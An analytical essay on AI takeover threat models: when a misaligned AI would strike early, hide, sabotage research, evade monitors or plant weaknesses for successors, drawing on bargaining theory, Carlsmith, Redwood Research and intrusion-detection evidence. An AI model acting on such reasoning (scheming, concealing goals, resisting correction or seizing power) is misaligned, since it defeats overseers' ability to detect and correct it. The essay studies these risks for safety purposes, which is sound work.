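If defenders say nothing about when the defences will be ready, the system attempts takeover after about two and a half months, with a 37.5% chance of success. If they announce the date, it makes its attempt on the last day before the defences are ready, with a 40% chance of success. The announcement makes the system much more likely to survive long enough to try, so it produces more failed attempts, but it also loses more than half the protection that the defences would have given.

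Announcing the hardening also provokes the more dangerous systems into acting at once, because a system with less than about a 9% chance of success on the day of the announcement does better to wait and strike after the defences are finished.

A much larger improvement in defences would also prompt weak systems to attempt takeover. If the new defences will cut the odds of success to a tenth, even a system with a 5% chance today makes its attempt on the last day before they take effect, when its chance has risen to about one in eight. About 68% of such systems fail and 10% succeed, compared with 34% and 3% if the defences arrive without notice.

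Fearon analyses the same motive between states. In his model, a rising state demands a share of whatever is in dispute in each period, and a declining state either accepts or fights. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will go from p₁ in this period to p₂ in the next. The declining state attacks now, whatever the rising state offers it today, if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the weight that both states give the next period relative to the present one, and c is the declining state's cost of fighting. With δ = 0.99, even a war that costs ten periods' worth of the whole prize is worth fighting if the rival's chance is about to go from 50% to 51%.

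The declining state need only fear the terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not a later attack. An AI system facing new controls could be in the same position. Its developers might promise to let it keep its present freedom, but nothing would force them to honour that promise once the controls were in place.

The cost of fighting matters little in this model because the rising state sets the terms. It will later offer the declining state only what that state could get by fighting, so the declining state gains little by waiting. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, so it is more willing to wait. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, a very patient declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than about 11 percentage points. More generally, Powell finds that fighting follows when the shift in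 power within one period is larger than what the two sides would save by avoiding a war. Since developers decide when an AI system runs and what it may do, the system's position is closer to that of Fearon's declining state.

The historical evidence for the motive is stronger than the evidence that it leads to an early strike. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. He argues that in 1914 fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders readier to risk a general war, but he doubts that the preventive motive alone produced the war, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Officers who expect a purge face a similar choice, and failed coups also provide evidence on whether new safeguards provoke the attacks they are meant to prevent.

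### Goldstein's bargaining model

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining theory of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest, so a side whose chance of winning is p can expect p(1 − d) from fighting. If that chance is 50% and war destroys a fifth of the pot, the side can expect 0.4, and it prefers war only if it now holds less than that. Because war destroys part of the pot, some peaceful division is always better for both sides than war, provided they agree on the odds and trust each other to keep to the deal.

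Goldstein expects both conditions to be hard to meet between humans and AI. AI capabilities are difficult to measure, and each side may analyse the evidence differently, so they may disagree about who would win. An AI that overestimates its chances might attack when it should have settled. Goldstein also worries that the two sides would lack the shared conventions, such as sparing civilians, that help states keep wars limited.

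Shifts in power make trust harder. Goldstein treats AI as the rising side because its capabilities tend to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly. Humans might attack first to prevent the shift, or the AI might expect this and strike before they do. An off-switch is particularly hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepts one has less power to enforce the rest of the deal.

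One of Goldstein's remedies is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. This would reduce the human motive for a first strike, but it could strengthen the AI's, because the AI would lose relative power if defences kept improving while its capabilities barely changed.

Goldstein also cites Fearon's later work, which argues that rational sides may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. That suggests introducing defences in small steps, so that no single step is worth a fight. But a hidden misaligned system cannot bargain, because asking for better terms would reveal what it wants. Defences that improve in small steps would give it the same reason to strike early as the steady improvement in the calculation above.

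## Whether a capable system would simply wait

Steadily improving defences would make a system attempt takeover earlier only if it had no better option. The main objection to the hardening claim, already present in Bostrom's treacherous turn and Kokotajlo's doubts about warning shots, is that a capable system nearly always has a better option, which is to hide. A system that can plan a takeover can also see that the attempt would fail, and leave it for later or for a successor.

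### The case for waiting

On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They accept that much weaker AI systems may cause disasters, but they don't expect harm to grow in proportion to ability. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. Systems too weak to be dangerous might never do anything clearly alarming.

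It is close to true by definition that a superintelligence's takeover attempt wouldn't fail, since the system would be sure to win. The hardening claim is about systems with a 5% or a 30% chance. A commenter on Boaz Barak's *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025), an OpenAI researcher's response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines an AI whose estimate of its own chance rises by one percentage point a day and which will try once the estimate reaches 23%. Everything looks fine for 22 days, and then the system commits itself fully. But an attempt with a 23% chance fails 77% of the time, so this system would probably give a warning. The objection that a capable system would simply wait only works if systems hold out for much better odds.

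Whether a capable system would wait depends on what it could gain by waiting. Carlsmith asks when a system would benefit from faking good behaviour in training, and identifies several conditions. The system's goals have to survive further training. A real opportunity has to arrive while the system still cares about the result, so a system that wants as many gold coins as possible within six months has no reason to prepare for an escape that will become possible in a year. The attempt has to have a fair chance of success, and enough of the power it wins has to serve the system's own goals. Waiting also has to be worth more to the system than pursuing its goals openly now.

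Any of these conditions can fail, but a system with no reason to wait may still have no reason to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith notes that the security of a prison affects whether prisoners plan to escape at all. A prisoner who gives up on escaping may turn to smuggling cigarettes, and a misaligned system that gives up on a takeover may likewise pursue small gains within its reach.

### Replacement by a successor

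AI companies release new models every few months, so a system hiding its goals may not have long to act. In Carlsmith's example, OpenAI guards GPT-6 too well for it ever to escape, but GPT-8, trained two years later, will be able to. GPT-6 secretly wants to make a certain data structure. Even if it preserves this goal by behaving well throughout its own training, that won't give GPT-8 the same goal. GPT-6 would have to influence the training of GPT-7, which would have to do the same for GPT-8. Each would need to know how to instil a goal and have a chance to do it under monitoring.

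None of this would be necessary if similar training produced similar goals. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to those of GPT-8, or of a rival company's model trained in a similar way, than to those of any given human. A GPT-6 that believed this could hide its misalignment and leave hidden weaknesses in the company's software for GPT-8 to use, even if the two had no agreement. Carlsmith finds this one of the more worrying reasons a system might hide.

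*Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is more doubtful about shared goals. If training picks a system's goals more or less at random from the many compatible with good performance, two misaligned systems will rarely want the same thing. A system that cares about its own future gains nothing if a successor takes over. Developers could also make a shared goal less likely by changing the training data between generations.

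This disagreement greatly affects the stopping rule. In the earlier calculations, the system that struck at once with a 5% chance of success regarded replacement as no better than defeat. Suppose instead that it thinks its successors have a 40% chance of taking over, and that it values their victory a quarter as much as its own. Replacement is then worth 10% of a win. If a failed attempt would alert the developers and ruin its successors' chances, the system will never strike while its own chance is below 10%, however soon it expects to be replaced. With the same replacement risk as before, it waits until its chance is about 32%. Developers replace 89% of such systems before they reach that point, and the share that try and fail drops from 95% to about 8%.

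Better defences don't necessarily make an early takeover attempt more attractive than waiting. If they halve the chance of success for the present system and its successors alike, the best date for an attempt stays the same. The system has a reason to act sooner only if it expects the defences to improve faster than its successors do. A company that wanted weak systems to reveal themselves might do better to vary how it trains each generation.

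### Goals that change in training

Training may also change what a system wants before it gets its opportunity. Carlsmith describes a system that behaves well in training only because it hopes to escape later and make paperclips. Its reward no longer depends on what it hopes to make, so further training could turn it into a system that wants to make staples instead. Carlsmith guesses that a system that foresaw this would not bother to behave well in training.

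In the stopping rule, this kind of drift has the same effect as a higher replacement risk. Suppose the value a system places on its future self's success shrinks at a rate of 0.25 per month, or about 22% in the first month. If the ordinary replacement risk is also 0.25, the system strikes when its chance of success reaches 50% instead of 75%, and the share of systems that try and fail rises from 9% to 24%.

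But a system might tolerate some drift in its goals. Carlsmith's paperclip system would still be fairly happy to see power go to a later version that insisted on blue paperclips and had to spend some of its resources on paint. A system might also expect a takeover attempt to make matters worse. Carlsmith compares it to a person trapped in a desert by a machine that rewards stacking bricks and gradually rewires the person's brain to do it better. If the person expects an escape attempt to fail and lead to more rewiring than compliance would, it makes sense to keep stacking.

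A system could set up its own mind so that any change to its goal would worsen its performance, which would make training less likely to change that goal. Carlsmith thinks this would be very hard for any system that is not wildly superhuman.

Some systems may wait because they wrongly believe that good behaviour will protect their goals. Training could favour this belief, because a system that holds it performs better in training than one that has given up on protecting its goals. Carlsmith points out that the paperclip system might then end up caring only about its reward. In that case it would never attempt a takeover for the sake of paperclips, and nobody would learn that it had once intended to.

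Drift is fastest during training, when a system probably has the least access to the outside world. Drift might therefore be more likely to lead to odd behaviour inside the company than to an attack on a power grid or a bank.

### Systems that misjudge their odds

A weak system might also attempt a takeover because it overestimates its abilities. Barak stresses that AI abilities develop unevenly, so a model that matches humans on an exam may do much better or worse than those humans at a related task. A system could be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how governments would respond.

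The more misaligned systems there are, the more likely it is that the first to attempt takeover has badly overestimated its chances. Suppose twenty such systems, all in place long enough to act, each plan to strike when they believe their chance of success is 75%. Their errors are independent, and a system with a true chance of 50% would usually estimate it at between 27% and 73%. The first of the twenty to strike would typically have a true chance of about 32%. With a hundred systems, it would be about 20%. Most first attempts would then fail, even though every system intended to wait for good odds.

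This effect is much weaker if the systems make the same mistakes. If similar training on similar data leads them to share four-fifths of the variation in their errors, the first of the twenty to strike has a true chance of success of about 57%. Several hundred copies of one model give little more protection than a single copy, because they all misjudge their odds in nearly the same way.

Companies could try to make systems overconfident on purpose. The commenter who imagined the 23% threshold suggests that a very cautious company might trick its AI into overestimating its chance of success by five percentage points. The AI would then attempt takeover on the 18th day, and the company would have to hope that the attempt failed. A fake opportunity would be safer, but Redwood Research thinks luring an early system into an attempt is unlikely to convince decision-makers that its successor is too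 dangerous to deploy without much stronger safeguards.

Tests like these also teach systems to be suspicious. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities to escape hard to tell apart from traps, which makes scheming riskier. A system that expects traps will underrate its real chances and wait longer. Traps therefore make the company safer but weaken the hardening claim, because a system that has held back from many fake opportunities may also hold back from a real one that would have exposed it.

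### Rivals and copies

Several misaligned systems might be unable to wait even if each would prefer to. Suppose two systems have the same rising chance of a successful takeover, and each knows about the other and its aims. If one succeeds, the other gets nothing, and if one fails, the developers find and remove both. Each would want to act just before the other. If one plans to act when the chance reaches 75%, the other does better by acting at 74%, which gives the first a reason to act at 73%, and so on back to the first day, when both have a 5% chance.

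An agreement between the two systems would stop the race. If both could be trusted to wait for 75% and then split the winnings, and developers always replaced both or neither, each could expect about 14% of the value of a full takeover, compared with 5% from striking on the first day.

The race also requires each system to know what the other is planning, and a misaligned system that hides from people probably hides from other AI systems too. Suspicion alone has a smaller effect. Suppose a system in the base case thinks there is a chance of 0.5 per month that an unknown rival will act first and end its opportunity. This raises its total risk from 0.25 to 0.75 per month, so it strikes when its chance of success reaches 25%. Most systems would still be replaced or pre-empted before that point, but three-quarters of the attempts that occurred would fail.

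Carlsmith considers a second-tier company's AI system, which expects a general AI uprising in a few years. By then, many AI systems with different values would be competing for power, and this one might get only a small share or none. This weakens its reason to wait, but it doesn't improve its chances of winning alone now.

Opinions differ on how easily such systems could cooperate. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that wants paperclips, which examines the code of an AI that wants staples and finds a hidden commitment to share the gains from a takeover. With current kinds of neural network, this would require that the staple AI could write such a commitment into its own weights, that AI systems had learned to read such weights reliably, and that they had hidden this progress from people. Carlsmith considers these strong assumptions for systems only somewhat more capable than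 humans.

Cooperation between generations is harder still, because the later system may not exist when the earlier one has to decide. GPT-6 might leave a hidden weakness for GPT-8 in the hope of a reward, but GPT-8 could use it and give nothing in return. Yudkowsky answers that GPT-8 might reward GPT-6 anyway, if it reasoned that GPT-6 had helped only because it correctly predicted the reward. Carlsmith isn't sure that AI systems would manage this in a world that humans still control. Redwood Research guesses that a weak system would usually do better to trade with people, because they are there to negotiate with.

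Copies of the same model can cooperate more easily, but there are many of them. Barak argues that even if every copy correctly calculated whether to escape, some of those that tried might be detected. If a thousand copies each ran a 0.1% risk of detection, developers would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. This argument assumes that each copy thinks escape is worth attempting. If the copies reason alike and know how many of them there are, they can all see that one discovery would expose the rest, and may all decide not to try.

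### Smaller misdeeds first

Barak mainly argues that a takeover attempt would not be the first sign of trouble. AI abilities have grown continuously, and companies keep deploying models on longer tasks with more freedom. If models were becoming inclined to secretly pursue their own goals, Barak expects that people would see increasingly large failures long before a model could take over the world. To stay hidden until then, a model would have to conceal its aims every time while still making mistakes at everything else. A system that already controlled a medium-sized company, and could use it for its own ends, would have to keep pretending to be aligned so that a successor could take over the world.

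Barak still warns that people might explain the failures away, so that humanity "had many shots and missed them all". The AI agent intrusions of 2026 came within a year of the review. Whatever the agents' motives were, the intrusions fit the prediction that failures would grow.

Carlsmith's discussion of ambition supports part of this argument. Many people would like to have a billion dollars, but few try to found billion-dollar companies, because doing so demands a lot and usually fails. A system that wanted at least one paperclip would rather make a dozen now and be retrained than hide for years in the hope of a takeover that would add little. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible might expect to make 10⁷⁰ after a takeover, so it would wait even if success was very unlikely. Small misdeeds would therefore mostly reveal systems with modest aims, because the systems most interested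 in taking over would have the most reason to avoid them.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a related problem in reply to Barak. In his example, all scheming systems above some level of ability can reliably hide, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers below the first level, which may differ from the others because they are bad at hiding. Researchers would often fail to detect schemers just below that level, so they could not be sure whether a new training method had removed the scheming or made the system slightly better at hiding it. Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic. He agreed with Barak that people would probably be able to study real scheming systems in advance, but thought this could easily go badly.

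One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him more directly. The co-author expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models become more aware of their situation and companies give them more safety training, which would look like progress. Companies have a commercial reason to train against the misbehaviour they can see, but this need not remove its cause. They also tolerate some misbehaviour in a model that is useful enough. If the co-author is right, the growing failures Barak describes may be visible for a while and then give way to a quiet period in which the remaining misaligned systems hide well.

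Another commenter thought that a system capable of moderate harm would expect people to shut it down or supervise it more closely if it caused such harm. It would therefore avoid the harm and instead pass on its goals through the training data that companies have it write for the next model. It would need to know what the data were for, but it would not need to hack anything. However, its successor would also learn from other data, and Carlsmith's doubts about whether GPT-6 could control GPT-7's goals apply here too.

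Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast for failed attempts to appear. Writing in 2025, he did not expect an AI to scheme against its company, take over the company's data centre or win its leaders' trust, and cause further trouble before people caught it. He added that if such incidents happened repeatedly, people would have several chances to learn how to control systems that strong. He also warned that tests detect only some kinds of misalignment, so successive models may look better aligned while the kinds that the tests miss get worse.

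The time people would have to catch a takeover attempt depends partly on how quickly new models arrive. Barak gives an optimistic example of AI systems improving themselves, in which training one model takes eight months, the next takes four, and the one after that takes two. If systems were dangerous but beatable for those first three generations, people would have 14 months to see an attempt and respond. If those three generations came later in the sequence, at one month, two weeks and one week, people would have less than two months. Barak doubts that AI development is heading for such a sequence, because new models depend on chips and power that take time to build.

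Faster progress could lead a misaligned system to attempt takeover at lower odds of success, because successors would replace it sooner. Suppose a model's average life falls from eight months to two, while its odds of success grow at the same rate as in the base case. If it doesn't value its successors' victory, it would attempt takeover when its chance of success reaches 50%, instead of about 88%. Rapid progress could thus produce more failed attempts and leave people less time to use what they learned from them. But if the system's odds also grew four times as fast, it would still wait for about 88% and would get there sooner.

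### Confessing or bargaining

A weak misaligned system may also have a better option than striking or hiding. Redwood Research introduces it with a story set in March 2028, in which an AI company has automated software engineering with a model called CoCo-Q. The model is misaligned and would like to seize power. It finds several security flaws in its data centre, but no way to exploit them that is worth the risk of discovery. It does most of its work honestly, quietly sabotages research that might expose it, and never attempts a takeover. In December the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

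The company's controls deter CoCo-Q, so there is no major incident, and company leaders and governments ignore calls to slow down.

Redwood Research proposes that the company should have offered CoCo-Q a deal. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and the AI could choose any harmless way for the foundation to spend it. In return, the AI would stop its sabotage, report the security flaws it had found, and show how it could reason without its monitors noticing. This would give people much of the evidence that a failed takeover attempt might give, without the attack. The proposal is for systems with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, directly or through a successor.

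The reward needed to secure a system's cooperation would depend on what it gives up by cooperating. Suppose it has no realistic chance of taking over itself but, as in the earlier example, values its successors' prospects at 10% of a takeover. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that people will deliver the reward, it will want one worth at least 20% of a takeover. If its satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources, that means a fifth of the resources a takeover would bring. A system that would be nearly as happy with one data centre to run as it liked would need far less. Defences that halved its successors' chances would also halve the reward needed, and training that gave those successors different goals would reduce it further. Hardening may therefore do more to encourage confessions than to provoke attacks.

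The biggest obstacle is that the system has little reason to trust the offer. It would reveal its misalignment at the start, and the company could then retrain it and pay nothing. By default it would also forget the negotiation afterwards, while the company would keep a record. Redwood Research suggests that the company promise compensation for the confession itself, even if the two sides agree on nothing else. A foundation would help because the system would then mainly have to trust the foundation's trustees rather than the company. Making small deals with current models and paying promptly would build a record of kept promises.

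A company that regularly used fake opportunities and false information to expose scheming would damage that record and find it harder to persuade a real schemer that an offer is genuine. Redwood Research suggests a norm under which companies never lie to an AI when the prompt contains a special marker that only they can produce. A company could then leave the marker out of its traps and include it in its offers, although a system would still have to believe that the company kept to the norm.

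People would also have trouble trusting the system. Once deals are well known, an honest model might claim to be a schemer for no particular reason, or because it picked up the idea from its training data. Redwood Research would therefore pay only for help from systems that really were scheming, and would hold most of the money until better tools could establish whether the system had kept its side of the deal. A system that wants its reward soon would find this unattractive, and a confession that nobody can yet verify might not persuade a government to delay the next model. But engineers can check some kinds of help at once, such as a report of a security flaw in the data centre.

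## Whether layered computer defences make intruders visible

A premature takeover attempt serves as a warning only if someone notices it. Most ways for an AI system to gain control outside its developer's servers would begin with breaking into other computers, and security engineers have studied for decades how to detect intruders. Their main reason for optimism is that a break-in takes many steps. If defenders protect a network in layers, so that getting past one barrier only leads to the next, they have a chance to notice the intruder at each step.

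### An alarm at every step

The best-known version of this argument is in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper by engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin. It divides an intrusion into seven stages, called the kill chain after a military term for finding and striking a target. The intruder has to complete every stage, so defenders can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. For each stage, the paper also lists something that could detect the intruder.

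| Stage | What the intruder does | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Analysis of website visits |
| Weaponization | Builds malicious code into a file | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, for example by email | An alert user |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, often through a software flaw | Intrusion detection on the machine |
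| Installation | Puts in a way to return | Intrusion detection on the machine |
| Command and control | Connects the machine to an outside server | Network intrusion detection |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, does damage or moves to other machines | Audit logs |

The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. Suppose an intruder takes n steps, and each step has a chance d of raising an alarm that somebody acts on. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

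1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If an intruder must take ten steps, and each independently has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Defenders would notice nearly half of all intruders within the first three steps.

The 89% figure depends heavily on the alarms working independently. Suppose that 30% of the time a single blind spot disables every alarm at once, perhaps because the intruder is using a device that no monitoring tool covers. The chance of noticing the intruder falls to 0.7 × 89%, or about 62%. Extra layers would barely help, since twenty steps instead of ten would raise the chance only to 69%, and no number of steps could raise it above 70%. Halving the chance of a blind spot to 15% would help more, raising the chance of detection to 76% with ten steps. Such blind spots may arise because only five kinds of detection cover the seven stages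 in the table.

An overworked security team can also create a blind spot. Suppose half of an intruder's steps trigger an alarm and the team investigates 40% of alarms. If it picks alarms at random, each step still has a 20% chance of leading to discovery, and the chance of discovery over ten steps is again 89%. But if the team investigates every alarm in two weeks out of five and none in the other three, an intrusion that starts and ends in the same week has only about a 40% chance of discovery.

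Hutchins and colleagues illustrate their method with three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin's network in March 2009. On 3 March, five employees received an email about an engineering conference, with an attachment that exploited a flaw Adobe had disclosed but not yet repaired. Analysts detected it and recorded its details. A second email came the next day, on a different subject and from a different network address, but with the same sender and hidden program for getting back into the machine. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender and subject, and exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. The intruders had reused the network address from the second attempt and the hidden program from both earlier ones, and the defenders blocked the attempt. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and repaired it in May.

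The Lockheed Martin example is good evidence that a failed attempt can help defenders stop a more sophisticated one. It is weaker evidence about how often defenders notice intruders, since the company's own team chose it and could not have described an intrusion it had missed. The method also relies on intruders repeating themselves, which Hutchins and colleagues argue they must do because building new tools for every attempt would cost too much. An AI system that writes software cheaply has less need to reuse its tools. However, many copies of one model would probably approach a task similarly, so defenders who had caught one copy would know something about how to find the others.

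Hutchins and colleagues also explain why defenders should study attempts that fail. If a filter blocks an email because it recognises the sender, the attachment may contain new malicious code that nobody will see unless an analyst opens the file. The next email might get past the filter. Blocking an intruder early also has a drawback for the hardening claim, because it leaves less evidence of the intruder's aims. None of the three attempts reached the last stage, so analysts could judge the intruders' aims only from their targets and tools. Defences that stop an AI system at the delivery stage prevent harm, but they might record only a malicious email.

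### How long intruders stay hidden

The most widely used measurements come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches for its clients. Its main figure is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. A press article republished on the site Fixed Intel gives earlier medians from the same series of 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023, so nearly all of the improvement came before the last three years.

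Victims were also the first to detect 52% of intrusions in 2025, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders told them about 34%, and the attackers told them about the remaining 14%. Victims who detected the intrusion themselves did so after a median of nine days, compared with 25 days for those who learned of it from outsiders.

Some of the fast discoveries involve attackers who wanted the victim to know. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to demand payment for unlocking a company's files, and in 2025 attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases. More cases of this kind would shorten the median time to discovery even if defenders had become no better at finding intruders who hide. The median was 122 days for spies, who are a closer comparison for an AI system seeking lasting control, and also for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies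 under false identities.

A dwell time of 122 days is about four months, the same time the system in the earlier base case waits before it strikes. If such a system broke into outside networks on its first day and hid as well as these spies did, defenders would have roughly an even chance of finding it before it acted. Their real chance would be lower, because Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant then investigated.

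How much the missing cases matter depends on how many there are, which nobody knows. Suppose 60 out of every 100 intrusions are discovered and 40 never are. The median for all 100 is then the fiftieth-shortest dwell time, which is longer than about five-sixths of those discovered. If the median for the 60 discovered intrusions is 14 days, the fiftieth could easily have lasted months. If more than half of all intrusions were never found, there would be no overall median. A rise in the published median can also be good news, because uncovering an old, well-hidden intrusion adds a long dwell time to the list.

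Mandiant describes a malicious program called BRICKSTORM that lives on devices that cannot run ordinary detection software, such as those that connect a company's network to the internet. Cases involving BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, the record of how it got in is usually gone. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping logs for much longer, storing them centrally, and looking for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious files. Keeping logs longer would not reveal the intruder any sooner, but it would help investigators work out what the intruder had done.

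Recovery can also fail when backups share a weakness with the main network. Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs increasingly attack backups and the systems that control user accounts. If a company manages its backups through the same accounts as its other systems, an intruder who controls those accounts can destroy the backups along with everything else. Mandiant therefore recommends a separate recovery environment that would survive the loss of the main network.

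### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Capable intruders have sometimes stayed hidden in well-defended networks for far longer than the usual figures suggest. SolarWinds makes software that many large organisations use to manage their networks. By September 2019, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered the company's network. From March 2020 they used its software updates to reach its customers. Up to 18,000 customers installed a compromised update, and the intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. They remained undetected until December 2020.

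Many victims of the SolarWinds hack had several layers of defence, but each layer treated software from established suppliers as trustworthy, so one compromised supplier weakened them all. FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the hack while investigating a theft of its own tools. One clue was a second phone registered to an employee's account without the employee's knowledge.

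The number of victims also made the intruders more likely to be noticed. If each of 100 organisations had an independent 5% chance of noticing within nine months, the chance that at least one would notice is over 99%. An AI system that needed control of many organisations would face the same problem, and this is one of the better reasons to expect people to notice a takeover attempt. But a discovery in the ninth month would be too late if the system needed only three months. Having many victims would also help less if they all relied on the same few products, because their chances of noticing would not be independent.

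Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, stayed hidden in some networks for years because it mostly behaved like an ordinary administrator and did little that alarms were designed to catch. Microsoft described its activities in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access in some cases for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis.

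This is the nearest real example of an intruder that gains a foothold and waits. Investigators found many of the intrusions before the group used them to do damage, which counts in favour of defences that people keep improving. But a waiting intruder cannot set off alarms on steps it has not yet taken. In the layered arithmetic, an intruder that has completed three of ten steps has faced only a 49% chance of discovery. If its remaining seven steps take an hour, the other alarms can sound only during that hour.

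### Decoys

Most alarms have to distinguish an intruder from thousands of people doing their jobs. A decoy avoids this problem. It is a fake computer, file or password that no employee has any reason to use, so almost anyone who touches it is either an intruder or someone who came across it by mistake.

The largest controlled test of decoys was the Tularosa study, which took place mostly in 2017 and was first described in *The Tularosa Study* (2019). *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 participants. They were professional red teamers, who attack networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same network, which had 50 real computers. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real from a distance but did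 not respond to an attack. The researchers also told about half of each group that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it was true.

| Decoys present | Told there might be deception | Participants | Successful break-ins reported, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 |

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. At least 52% of their commands that named a particular machine were aimed at decoys. Decoys may also have reduced theft. Thirteen participants took valuable files when there were no decoys and six did when there were, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

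The warning alone had no statistically significant effect on any measure, although the table appears to show one. When there were also real decoys, the warning made participants easier to detect. Those who knew there might be deception set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who did not know, and set off about 60% more alarms over the day. Some apparently went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys and complained that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy).

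This result bears on whether defenders should keep their defences secret. In the earlier calculations, a system that knew about strong defences held back from an attempt it would otherwise have made and probably lost. The red teamers could not hold back, because their job was to attack.

The perfect detection rate is partly due to the design, in which half of the machines were decoys. An attacker who contacted ten machines at random would miss every decoy less than once in a thousand tries. If only five machines in 100 were decoys, an attacker would contact at least one 42% of the time after trying ten machines and 97% of the time after trying 50. Decoys are therefore best at catching intruders who explore widely. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) cites a weaker result, in which decoys on websites detected 67% of 150 participants with few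 false alarms.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) also describes an earlier trial with one team of three red teamers on a working research network. Decoys made up 19% of the machines but received 83% of the team's attacks. When attacks failed, the red teamers tended to blame their own typing or their tools. In a later round, Ferguson-Walter told them there were decoys when there were none, and they confidently identified some real machines as fakes. In the last round, they received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material, and they avoided detection but had to work more slowly and use older techniques.

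The last round is probably the best guide to how a capable AI system would fare, because such a system may have read the product manuals during training. It suggests that decoys would still delay the system. Other effects of decoys might not carry over to AI. Ferguson-Walter attributes much of their success to the limits of human attackers, who get frustrated, doubt themselves and persist with a failing plan because they have already spent time on it. *The Moonraker Study* (2020), a controlled experiment with deception on the computers themselves, likewise found that deception prevented some participants from completing their task and left them more confused. AI systems may or may not share these weaknesses, but a decoy's alarm would work either way.

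The Tularosa participants had nothing to fear from being noticed, because no defenders were watching. Only their instructions, which cast them as spies, encouraged them to keep quiet. Ferguson-Walter thinks the short time limit probably made many of them more aggressive or less cautious. A real intruder with months to spare would presumably set off fewer alarms, or at least set them off later.

### AI attackers without defenders

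*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared how far seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could carry an attack without human help on two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models got further when they could use more computation, with no sign of levelling off. A defence that works mainly by making intrusion take more effort may therefore be weaker against an AI system whose operator can supply more computation.

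The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

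These tests measured whether the models could finish an attack, and provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice it. The networks had no active defenders, and no defensive tools tried to stop the models. The institute recorded some of the security alerts the models set off, but setting them off had no consequences for the model. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and responses to attacks in progress.

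As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack. An attacker would get through all of them without an alarm only 19% of the time. A model that finished 60 in 100 attempts on an undefended network would then finish about 12 in 100, and most of the 88 failures would set off an alarm. If a single blind spot disabled all the alarms 30% of the time, the success rate would rise to about 26 in 100.

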